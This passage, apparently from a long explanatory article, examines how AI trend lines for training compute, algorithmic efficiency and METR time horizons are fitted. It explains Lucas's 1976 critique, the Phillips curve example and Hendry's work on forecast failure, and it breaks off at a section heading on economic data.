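# The Lucas critique and regime change as a threat to AI trend extrapolation

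## AI trend lines and how they are fitted

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data, usually a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending it into the future. It is common in artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists it among the field's methods, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

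In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people adapt their decisions to the policies they live under, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change when the policy does. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a possible objection to any AI forecast based on a trend line, because growth in AI depends on decisions by governments, investors and AI companies. Judging the objection requires knowing what the trend lines are and how researchers fit them.

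### Logarithmic plots and doubling times

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and quadruples every year, to 400, 1,600 and 6,400. On an ordinary plot, the curve bends sharply upward and the early values are almost invisible. On a logarithmic plot, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so the four points fall on a straight line. Their base-10 logarithms are 2.0, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.8, a rise of 0.6 each year. Researchers would call this growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Quadrupling is doubling twice, so the doubling time is six months.

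The general form of such a line is

$$\log_{10} y = a + b\,t$$

where $y$ is the quantity, $t$ the date in years, $a$ the starting level and $b$ the slope. The quantity multiplies by $10^b$ each year and doubles every $12 \times 0.301 / b$ months. A straight line on a logarithmic plot therefore means a constant growth rate, and extending the line means assuming that the rate will stay constant.

### Training compute

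Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez fitted an early trend line to it for the AI company OpenAI in 2018. Using data from 15 systems, they found that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than a tenfold rise each year.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a gentler slope in a larger sample of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It regressed the logarithm of training compute on publication date and found that compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. The paper fitted a separate trend to a small group of very large models, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015. Their training compute started two to three orders of magnitude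 above the older trend and doubled about every 10 months. Alex Lyzhov had earlier looked at 2018 to 2020 alone and found a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues attributed these disagreements to small samples and the assumption of a single trend.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, is the main keeper of such data today, and its database covers more than 3,200 systems. Its May 2024 paper *Training compute of frontier AI models* counted a model as "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI fitted several shapes to the data, including a straight line, a line with a kink and a line with a jump. The straight line gave growth of 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024. A line with a kink around 2018 fitted better, and its recent slope was 4.2× a year. Including two later versions of AlphaGo, which used exceptional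 amounts of compute for their time, lowered that slope to 3.3×. Epoch AI summarized the growth as 4–5× a year and recommended that range as the baseline for expectations of future growth.

As a check, the researchers started from GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model (about 3×10²³ FLOP), and extended a line at 4× a year. The line reached 1×10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. This was close to their estimate for GPT-4, 2×10²⁵ FLOP, but the 4× rate came from data that included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models in general and 6.9× for frontier models. Extended to March 2023, those two rates give values that differ by more than a factor of eight.

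The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) as updated on 5 November, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6×, and differences within that range compound over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the 5× rate to 2030 and arrives at roughly 3,000 times the compute of today's largest training runs. Five years at 4× would give about 1,000 times, and five years at 6× nearly 8,000.

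### Algorithmic efficiency

Models also improve because developers find algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often multiply training compute by this gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a single figure called effective compute. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since some reference year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3×10²⁵ FLOP.

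Nobody can read efficiency off a record of chips and hours, so researchers infer it. Epoch AI's first fit for language models came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they had scores on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula in which a model's prediction error falls as its number of parameters $N$ (its adjustable internal values) and its amount of training data $D$ grow. They then replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow with the calendar:

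$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's publication date in years, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are constant rates that the researchers estimated from the data. Under these equations, if two models have the same size and amount of data, the one published later performs better, and its advantage depends only on the gap between the dates. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to compute requirements falling by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

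Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places many AI tests on one scale and finds faster efficiency growth than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 fit, reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that efficiency grows about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Part of the rise comes from counting more of the training process. The 2024 fit covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the newer guess includes later training. Most of the uncertainty, however, comes from limited data, because few developers publish what they spend on training and capability tests go out of date too fast to support a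 long series. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that sources still differ by an order of magnitude.

### METR's time horizon

Compute and efficiency are inputs to AI development. The most widely extrapolated series for outputs tracks the time horizons of AI models and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate, unless another rate is given.

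*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure. The researchers assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research, ranging from single steps that take a person about a second to projects that take about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, for more than 2,500 hours in total, then tested 13 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, which fell to about 15 minutes when the required success rate was 80%.

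The researchers fitted the trend line last, by regressing the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date alone. They found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Extrapolating the line put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Any single model's horizon is uncertain. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors wrote on METR's website that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that the slope was the number that mattered. Horizons had by then grown about sixfold in nine months, well ahead of the original trend line. The slope is also uncertain. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about three months, which they considered too fragile to extrapolate. When METR (2026) revised its task set,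 it also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The table puts the main fits in common units.

| Series | Source of the fit | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11.5× |
| Training compute | Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | about 6 months | about 4× |
| Training compute, frontier language models | Epoch AI | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |
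| Algorithmic efficiency, pre-training | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 8 months | just under 3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all training | Epoch AI | best guess, early 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10× |
| Time horizon | Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | about 3.3× |

### What the date stands for

Most of these fits use the date as their only predictor, with no term for a company's budget, a law or the supply of chips. Such factors can affect the forecast only if they affected the past data, and then only as part of an average slope.

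Yet that slope results from people's decisions. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller share to better hardware. It currently estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by about 1.5× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly the observed 5× a year, which is consistent with that account. The regression of compute on time fits this growth but has no variable for who paid for it or why.

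Efficiency estimates have a similar gap. Ho conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that the 2024 fit made software progress depend on time alone, and so assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, had argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The date may also be a proxy for compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the advantage of newer designs over older ones grew with the scale of training. It attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the replacement of the LSTM, an older kind of network, by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the pattern holds at the scale of frontier models, which the experiments did not reach, much of the apparently steady progress comes from using a few inventions with ever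 more compute, and it would slow if compute growth slowed.

A forecaster can put something other than the date on the right-hand side. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of the time horizon to the growth of compute:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

For the last term, the study uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which show growth slowing from about 2028. If compute grows half as fast, measured as the slope on a logarithmic plot, so does the horizon. The forecast therefore depends explicitly on one company's plans. The method still fits the ratio of growth rates to past data and assumes that it will stay the same.

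### Regimes

For the purposes of the Lucas critique, a regime is the set of rules, incentives and expectations under which the actors behind a data series make their decisions. A regime change is a lasting change in any of these, not a one-off shock that leaves them in place. A law requiring a government licence for every very large training run would be a regime change, while a factory fire that held up chip deliveries for three months would be a shock.

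Writers on AI trends sometimes use "regime" differently. Sevilla and colleagues describe two "trend regimes", before and after the arrival of deep learning, meaning two stretches of data with different slopes. A slope can change without any change in rules or incentives, for instance because a technique turns out to work better at scale. Rules or incentives can also change without affecting the slope. Sometimes the two probably change together. Sevilla and colleagues write that large corporations trained the very large models that appeared from late 2015, and that bigger budgets presumably allowed the break with the earlier trend.

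Forecasters usually attach a condition to their trend lines. In 2024 Epoch AI expected growth of 4–5× a year to hold in the near future "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". Such a forecast does not cover what happens if the condition fails. If circumstances change permanently for the companies, investors and governments behind a trend, there may be no reason to expect the old slope to continue.

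## Lucas's 1976 argument that fitted relationships change with policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticized the statistical models of the whole economy that governments then used to compare policies. His best-known example was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips had found that, over nearly a century, UK wages rose fastest when unemployment was low. In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (1960), Samuelson and Solow named this relationship the Phillips curve, applied it to prices instead of wages, and suggested that policymakers might treat it, at least in the short run, as a menu of combinations of inflation and unemployment. If the curve was stable, a government could accept 4% inflation instead of 2% and have lower unemployment for as long as it kept inflation at 4%.

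Historians disagree about how much this idea influenced policy. *The Samuelson-Solow Phillips curve and the great inflation* (Hall and Hart, 2012) argues that it helped create the conditions for high American inflation, although Samuelson and Solow had noted that the curve could shift. According to *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, economists of the 1960s did not read the 1960 paper as a case for inflation. But the large forecasting models did contain such a trade-off, and when economists used them to simulate permanently higher inflation, unemployment stayed permanently lower.

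Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that this could not happen, because the trade-off would disappear once workers and firms came to expect the higher inflation. Lucas agreed and extended their point into a general objection to the models. He presented a first draft in April 1973, according to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015). American inflation then reached 12% in December 1974, unemployment rose to about 9% in 1975, and the Phillips curve seemed to disappear from the data. Goutsmedt and colleagues think this timing explains much of the success of Lucas's paper, since readers could take it as an explanation of the 1970s as well as advice on building models.

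### The standard framework and Lucas's replacement

The models had a common form, which Lucas wrote as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$ (output, prices, employment and so on), $x_t$ is policy and other outside influences, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The function $F$ links them, and $\theta$ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. One of these might be the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To compare two tax policies, an economist would estimate $\theta$, set $x_t$ to each policy's future tax rates, run the model once for each policy and see which outcome was better.

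This procedure works only if $\theta$ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses. Lucas saw no reason to expect that. The numbers in $\theta$ describe how people and companies behave, and decisions to save, invest or sign a wage contract depend on expectations about the future. Keeping $\theta$ fixed while changing the policy therefore means assuming that people do not change their expectations of future policy in response.

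Lucas observed that forecasters did not treat $\theta$ as fixed in practice. They rarely used the available data from 1929 to 1946, they often re-estimated their equations, and they adjusted the result by hand after a run of errors in one direction. He thought these habits were sensible and did not dispute that the models forecast well over short periods. He believed part of the drift in $\theta$ came from people adapting to changing conditions, though he allowed for other causes, such as technological change.

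His replacement has two equations:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

The first equation describes policy as a rule that responds to the state of the economy. The numbers in $\lambda$ define the rule, and $\eta_t$ is a random departure from it. If a central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for every extra point of inflation, 1.5 is one of the numbers in $\lambda$. An unusual decision in one month is part of $\eta_t$. A regime change is a change in $\lambda$. It affects the economy by changing the path of policy and by changing people's behaviour, $\theta(\lambda)$, as they adjust to the new rule. Economists who kept $\theta$ fixed counted only the first effect.

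### The two premises and what they assume

At the end of the paper, Lucas reduced his argument to a syllogism. The first premise is that the structure of an econometric model consists of people's optimal decision rules. A decision rule is how someone's choices depend on what they observe and expect. The premise assumes that people do the best they can given their expectations, so the fitted numbers reflect those expectations even if the model has no variable for them. For instance, the share of an extra dollar that households spent in the past depended partly on whether they expected the extra dollars to keep coming.

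The second premise is that optimal decision rules change systematically when the series that matter to the decision maker start to behave differently, for example when inflation becomes higher on average or more erratic. This assumes that people not only have expectations but also notice the change and alter how they forecast. Suppose that households always expect next year's inflation to equal the average of the past three years. A change of policy would not alter that habit, so an equation that includes the past three years of inflation could keep working.

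Lucas concluded that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models. His premises support this only for policies that change something the decision makers care about. They also don't establish how large the effect is, so a fitted relationship could change and still be accurate enough to use.

Lucas used the hypothesis of rational expectations to work out how people's forecasts would change. Muth (1961) proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". In a market for wheat, farmers' expectations of next year's price would centre on the price that a correct model of the market predicts from the same information. If the market changed, the way farmers forecast would change too. Muth did not claim that farmers solve equations, predict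 perfectly or all agree. Individual errors matter little in his model as long as they mostly cancel out.

Muth was trying to explain two findings from surveys of businesses. The average expectation in an industry was about as accurate as elaborate statistical models, but businesses generally underestimated how large changes would be. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* objects that Muth gave no realistic method for producers to form rational forecasts. Competition would remove producers who forecast badly only if forecasting well were worth its cost.

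Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that Lucas's criticism does not depend on the rational expectations hypothesis. If people adapt to a new policy in any way, the old value of $\theta$ may be wrong. Assuming rational expectations is one way to calculate the new value.

### Permanent and temporary policies

Lucas's first example was household spending. In Friedman's theory, people spend a constant share of their "permanent income", the steady income that would be worth as much as all the income they expect to receive. If incomes fluctuate in a particular way, the best estimate of permanent income is a weighted average of present and past incomes, with less weight on earlier years. In that case, an economist who fits an equation that relates spending to present and past incomes will get good results.

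Suppose the government announces that it will pay every household an extra $1,000 a year for ever. Households that believe the announcement raise their estimate of permanent income by the full $1,000 at once. The fitted equation predicts a slower response, because in the past a sudden rise in income was often temporary. If the weights fall by 40% with each earlier year and households value next year's dollar at 95 cents, the equation predicts 43% of the true response in the first year, 66% in the second and 79% in the third. If the payment grows at a steady rate instead, the error never disappears, because the equation averages smaller past payments while households take account of larger future ones.

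Expectations can matter even more for companies' investment. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment, treating every tax change as permanent. But governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that companies bring purchases forward during a recession. Lucas calculated how much the effect of a temporary credit differs from that of a permanent one.

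A company that buys a machine still owns most of it a year later, and the remaining part is worth what a buyer would then pay. If a credit is available at that time, buyers can get new machines cheaply and will pay less for old ones. The incentive to invest now therefore depends on both this year's credit and next year's:

$$(1+r)\,c_t - (1-\delta)\,E_t[c_{t+1}]$$

Here $c_t$ is the credit as a share of the machine's price, $E_t[c_{t+1}]$ is the credit companies expect next year, $r$ is the annual cost of capital and $\delta$ is the share of the machine that wears out in a year. In Lucas's model, the amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to this expression. He used $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$.

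If a company buys a $100 machine without any credit, it has spent $114 by the end of the year, including the cost of capital, and what remains of the machine is worth $85, so the year's use has cost $29. With a permanent 10% credit, the machine costs $90, or $102.60 by the end of the year, but what remains is worth only $76.50, because the next buyer can claim the credit too. The year's use then costs $26.10, just $2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit is certain to end within the year, what remains is worth the full $85, and the year's use costs only $17.60.

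The table applies the same arithmetic to the three policies Lucas compared. It leaves out the tax on profits, which would scale all the differences equally.

| What companies expect | Year's cost, credit off | Year's cost, credit on | Difference | Ratio to permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | about 4.5 |
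| Frequent but always temporary | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | about 7 |

A temporary credit is like a sale in a shop, where customers buy now because they expect prices to go back up. A permanent credit gives companies no reason to hurry. When the credit is off but companies expect one soon, they have a reason to wait, which is why a year's use costs $37.50 in the last row. This waiting accounts for a good part of the sevenfold effect. Lucas noted that his ratios compare years with and without the credit under the same policy. Compared with a country that never offers a credit, the temporary credit lowers the cost by $11.40, about four times as much as the permanent credit does.

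These figures come from a simplified model in which companies adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce the ratio, but still thought the credit's effect could be several times what Hall and Jorgenson had estimated. He did not try to correct their estimate for the credit that the United States introduced in 1962, because he would have needed to know how long companies expected it to last, and the policy was so new that they had little basis for predicting this. The same reasoning applies to other durable equipment whose future price depends on policy, such as AI chips.

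### The Phillips curve as a product of expectations

For the Phillips curve, Lucas used a model of producers in many separate markets. Each producer sees the price in its own market but not the general level of prices. If its price rises, the cause may be higher demand for its product, in which case producing more is worthwhile. The cause may also be general inflation, in which case its costs are rising too and it has no reason to produce more. Since it cannot tell, it assumes some of each and raises output a little. Adding up all the markets gives

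$$y_t - y_t^* = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(\pi_t - \pi_t^e)$$

The left side is the gap between output and its normal level, both in logarithms. On the right, $\pi_t$ is inflation and $\pi_t^e$ is the inflation producers expected. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly they respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others. In the fraction, the variance $\tau^2$ measures how much prices vary between markets, and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures how unpredictable the general price level is.

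Suppose everything in front of the bracket equals 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so producers expect 2%. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with zero inflation. An economist who plots these years finds a stable trade-off in which each extra point of inflation brings half a percent more output. If the government then runs 4% inflation every year, output rises at first. Once producers expect 4%, the bracket is zero and output is back to normal, with inflation twice as high as before. The government can keep output above normal only by repeatedly producing more inflation than producers expect.

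The slope can change as well. The fraction is one half when $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ are equal, but falls to one fifth if erratic policy makes $\sigma^2$ four times as large. Producers respond less because they have learned that a higher price usually means general inflation.

Some economists had tried to test for a permanent trade-off by adding past inflation rates to the equation and summing the coefficients. Lucas showed that this test could fail. In his model the true permanent effect is zero, but if half of any rise in inflation usually carries over into the following year, the coefficients sum to half the short-run effect.

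In *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner objected that Lucas had built his model to exclude every problem except one kind of mistaken belief about prices. The model contains a single good and includes little about demand. In Glasner's view, an example in which inflation has no lasting effect on output does not prove that this is true in general. The objection weakens the model as an account of actual economies, but it matters less for the narrower point that a stable fitted trade-off can disappear when a government tries to use it.

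How far such effects explain the 1970s is also in dispute. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, wrote that the evidence that policy changes had shifted the fitted relationships was mixed at best, but that the decade's supply shocks had definitely shifted them.

### Autonomy and structural parameters

Lucas wrote that most of his argument was already implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and Frank Knight, and he pointed readers to Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. Knight had argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that if all changes followed known laws, people could foresee them and their plans would not be upset. In his account, only changes that people fail to anticipate produce profits and losses. Expected and unexpected inflation differ in a similar way in Lucas's model.

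Econometricians had discussed the statistical side of the problem since the 1930s. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Ragnar Frisch complained in 1938 that the equations in Tinbergen's model of business cycles lacked "autonomy", meaning that they might stop holding if something else in the economy changed. Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. The relationship is useful for driving on that road, but it may fail if part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, so they have more autonomy.

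Haavelmo also showed how a relationship with little autonomy can fit the data very well. If several causes follow smooth paths over time, an economist can often write the outcome as a function of just one of them. The equation will fit as long as the paths continue, but it doesn't predict what happens if that cause changes by itself. Regressions of training compute or time horizons on the date alone are an extreme case.

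A relationship with little autonomy may still hold for decades if the conditions it depends on happen to stay the same. A long, straight trend line is therefore good evidence that the trend has persisted, but on its own it is weak evidence of how the trend would respond if those conditions changed.

A structural parameter is a quantity that stays the same when the policy in question changes. Marschak explained in 1953 why such parameters are useful, with an example that Heckman retells. Suppose a government plans to tax a good it has never taxed before. Buyers respond to the total price they pay, so if economists know how buyers and sellers respond to prices, they can add the tax to the buyers' price and calculate the new sales. If the government had taxed the good before, economists could look up what happened then.

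The method works only if the new policy resembles something in the past. A tax affects buyers much as a price rise does, so economists can use records of past price rises to predict its effect. Heckman's counterexample is a tax that varies at random, in an economy where people had never faced uncertainty. The data would not show how people would react, however well economists knew the old structural parameters.

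In Heckman's account, Lucas extended Marschak's analysis to people who make plans under uncertainty. The fitted equations leave out people's expectations, and their coefficients partly make up for the omission. Those coefficients can drift whenever the forces behind the expectations change, whether because of a new policy or something else.

Whether a relationship is structural is also a matter of degree. Haavelmo thought that any relationship might turn out to depend on a deeper one, and that finding autonomous relationships takes factual knowledge and intuition. Glasner makes a related argument against economists who treat individual behaviour as the fixed foundation of their models, because demand for a single product depends on the state of the whole economy.

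### Policies as rules that people understand

To use Lucas's two equations, economists have to find the function $\theta(\lambda)$, which describes how behaviour varies with the policy rule. If they have data from several regimes, they may be able to estimate it directly. Otherwise they can estimate things that policy is unlikely to change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use these to work out what people would do under the new rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early proposal, kept the existing models but simulated new policies on the assumption that people form expectations rationally.

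These methods require some idea of what people believe the policy to be, so Lucas thought that how a government changes policy affects whether anyone can predict the result. If it openly debates and adopts a new rule, people can work out what to expect, and economists can try to work out how they will respond. If it makes a series of separate decisions without a stated pattern, people learn about the change slowly and may notice only that policy has become less predictable. Their behaviour still changes, but economists cannot forecast how from past data. Lucas wrote that responses become predictable only when "agents and observers share a common view" of the shocks that both have to forecast.

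Lucas argued that economists can make quantitative comparisons only between rules, so nobody could establish from data that case-by-case decisions produce better results than fixed rules. He did not conclude that fixed rules are better. He knew of no theoretical argument against giving an official or a committee full discretion, and thought they might even do better.

Thomas Sargent, who helped develop these methods, later pointed out a problem with them. Suppose economists estimate a model assuming that people expect the current policy to continue, then use the model to recommend a better policy. If governments usually follow such advice, people with rational expectations would have anticipated the change, so the original assumption would have been wrong.

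Many real policies are hard to interpret and not announced in advance. Lucas accepted that his approach could not forecast their effects, but he saw no reason to think the old fitted equation would do any better.

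## Whether the argument applies to forecasts or only to policy evaluation

Lucas criticized economists who used fitted models to compare policies, whereas people who extend AI trend lines usually want to predict what will happen. The critique matters for both uses, but how much it matters depends on the question and on how far ahead the forecast extends.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

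A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, taking into account the chance that policy will change.

Suppose training compute will grow 5× a year under current rules but only 2× a year under a strict licensing law. Over three years, it grows by a factor of 125 without the law and 8 with it. Both figures are conditional forecasts. If the law has a 20% chance of passing immediately, the unconditional forecast is an 80% chance of 125 and a 20% chance of 8. The most likely outcome is 125, but a 90% interval must include 8.

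Suppose the forecaster has misjudged how companies would respond, and the true figure with the law is 30. The law would then cut compute by a factor of about 4 instead of 16, so the estimate of its effect is badly wrong. The unconditional forecast is wrong only about the less likely outcome.

An unconditional forecast requires predicting policy. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman proposed deriving that prediction from policymakers' targets and constraints. He thought this could improve forecasts, but it shifts attention from the effects of policies to the conditions that lead governments to choose them.

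A trend line may include an unstated prediction about policy. If the rules changed several times during the period the line was fitted to, its slope averages over those changes. Extending the line gives a reasonable unconditional forecast if future changes are about as frequent and as large as past ones, but it provides little information about any single change.

### Lucas on short and long forecasts

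Lucas aimed his argument at conditional forecasts. He thought the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting were unrelated to its value for comparing policies. He wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

His explanation was that forecasters already allowed for change in practice. He described their habits with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which the parameters drift:

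$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \xi_{t+1}$$

The parameters $\theta$ move by a random amount $\xi$ in each period, so the best way to forecast is to give old data little weight and use recent errors to adjust the estimates. Cooley and Prescott found that this method forecast well over short periods compared with models with fixed parameters, on both artificial data and real economic series.

The same model implies that forecasts become much less accurate the further ahead they are made. Suppose a quantity grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and this growth rate changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the forecaster knows today's rate exactly, a one-year forecast has a typical error of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.3. Errors in the growth rate accumulate, so the typical error is a factor of 5.5 after five years and about 90 after ten.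 Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model's long-run simulations were reliable.

Lucas thought that the part of the drift that comes from people adapting is systematic, not random. It is usually slow, so a forecaster can often ignore it for a few quarters, but he warned that ignoring it in longer forecasts would lead to "large, unpredictable errors". His concession therefore does not cover an AI forecast that runs for many years if rules or incentives change along the way and companies adapt to them.

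Lucas's argument applies even to some short-term forecasts. Some economists hoped that behaviour would change slowly enough for the old equations to predict a new policy's effects over the first few quarters. Lucas called this hope "both false and misleading". If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households know that their income will soon recover, so they cut their spending only a little. Spending as a share of after-tax income jumps at once, and the old equation is wrong from the start. Even when behaviour changes slowly, a policy's later harms still matter. Fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of the time, but they did not predict the worse trade-off between inflation and unemployment that followed.

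### Hendry's location shifts

The econometrician David Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, attributed most serious forecast failures to location shifts, which are unexpected changes in the average level or growth rate of a series. Such a shift makes a forecast fail whether or not anyone's decision rule has changed.

Hendry reached this conclusion by splitting the forecast error into its possible sources. In the simplest case, a forecaster has a correct and precisely estimated model, and the economy shifts just before the forecast. The error one period ahead is

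$$e_{T+1} = (\gamma^* - \gamma) - \alpha(\mu^* - \mu) + v_{T+1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average growth rate, and $\mu$ is the average value of a long-run relationship, such as the ratio of household spending to income. The starred values apply after the shift. The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the series responds when the relationship departs from its average, and $v$ is an ordinary random shock.

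Suppose households usually close half of any gap between their actual and normal ratios of spending to income each quarter, so $\alpha$ is −0.5. If they permanently raise the normal ratio by 2%, spending next quarter grows one percentage point faster than the model predicts. Each later one-quarter-ahead forecast has the same bias until someone re-estimates the model. The formula for the bias is the same whether households responded to a new tax rule or lenders invented a new kind of loan.

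For a plain trend line, only the change in $\gamma$ matters. If growth falls from 0.6 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the old line is too high by 0.2 orders of magnitude after one year and by a factor of ten after five.

The general breakdown of forecast error has eight terms, including mistakes in the model, imprecise estimates, a mismeasured starting point and changes in dynamics, meaning how the variables respond to their own and each other's past values. Most of the terms make forecasts less precise without pushing them in a consistent direction. A change in dynamics, for instance, affects the forecast in proportion to how far the series is from its average. Since the series is sometimes above average and sometimes below, the errors tend to cancel. A mismeasured starting point can cause a consistent error, but later data revisions correct it. Hendry therefore identified shifts in the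 average as the main cause of systematic failure.

After a shift in the growth rate, a rule that ignores all causes can forecast better than a model that correctly described the old economy. The rule predicts that the next change will equal the last one, so it adjusts within one period, while the model goes on making the same error. Hendry cites a test of the Norwegian central bank's model by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen. Over a single stretch of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the simple rule did worst. When the researchers split the same stretch into three forecasts of four quarters each, the simple rule came first more often than any other method. The rule's weakness is that it also carries random fluctuations forward into the next forecast.

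Hendry thought that sensible people would also use such rules, since some shifts can't be foreseen. The rules need not change when policy does, even though the forecasts they produce will. If people forecast this way, an equation based on recent changes could keep working under a new policy, which would remove much of the force of the Lucas critique. People could plausibly forecast this way when changes are unannounced. This is less plausible for a tax credit with a published end date, because a company that expected the credit to continue would be ignoring that date.

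The two explanations are compatible. Hendry accepted that changes in people's behaviour might cause a location shift, but he argued that forecasts fail because of the shift, so a failed forecast is not by itself evidence for the critique.

### A large change that tests rarely detect

Changes in dynamics do little harm to average forecasts, and for the same reason they are hard to find. Hendry showed this with simulated data for two variables, each of which depended on the previous values of both. He generated 120 observations and changed the coefficients halfway through:

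| Effect on | of the first variable's past value | of the second variable's past value |
|---|---|---|
| First variable | 0.50, unchanged | −0.20, then 0.20 |
| Second variable | −0.20, then 0.20 | −0.25, then 0.25 |

Three of the four effects reverse direction, while both averages stay at zero. Hendry repeated the simulation 1,000 times and applied a standard test for a break, using the critical values for a known break date, which make detection most likely. The test detected the change less than 25% of the time. In related work, he found that even small shifts in the average were easy to detect.

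Such a hidden change can be a serious problem for policy advice. When Hendry fitted one model to the whole sample, its estimates of how a shock to one variable affects the other sometimes matched the first half and sometimes the second. A government that relied on these estimates could push the economy in the wrong direction, even though the model had passed the test.

### The record in economic data

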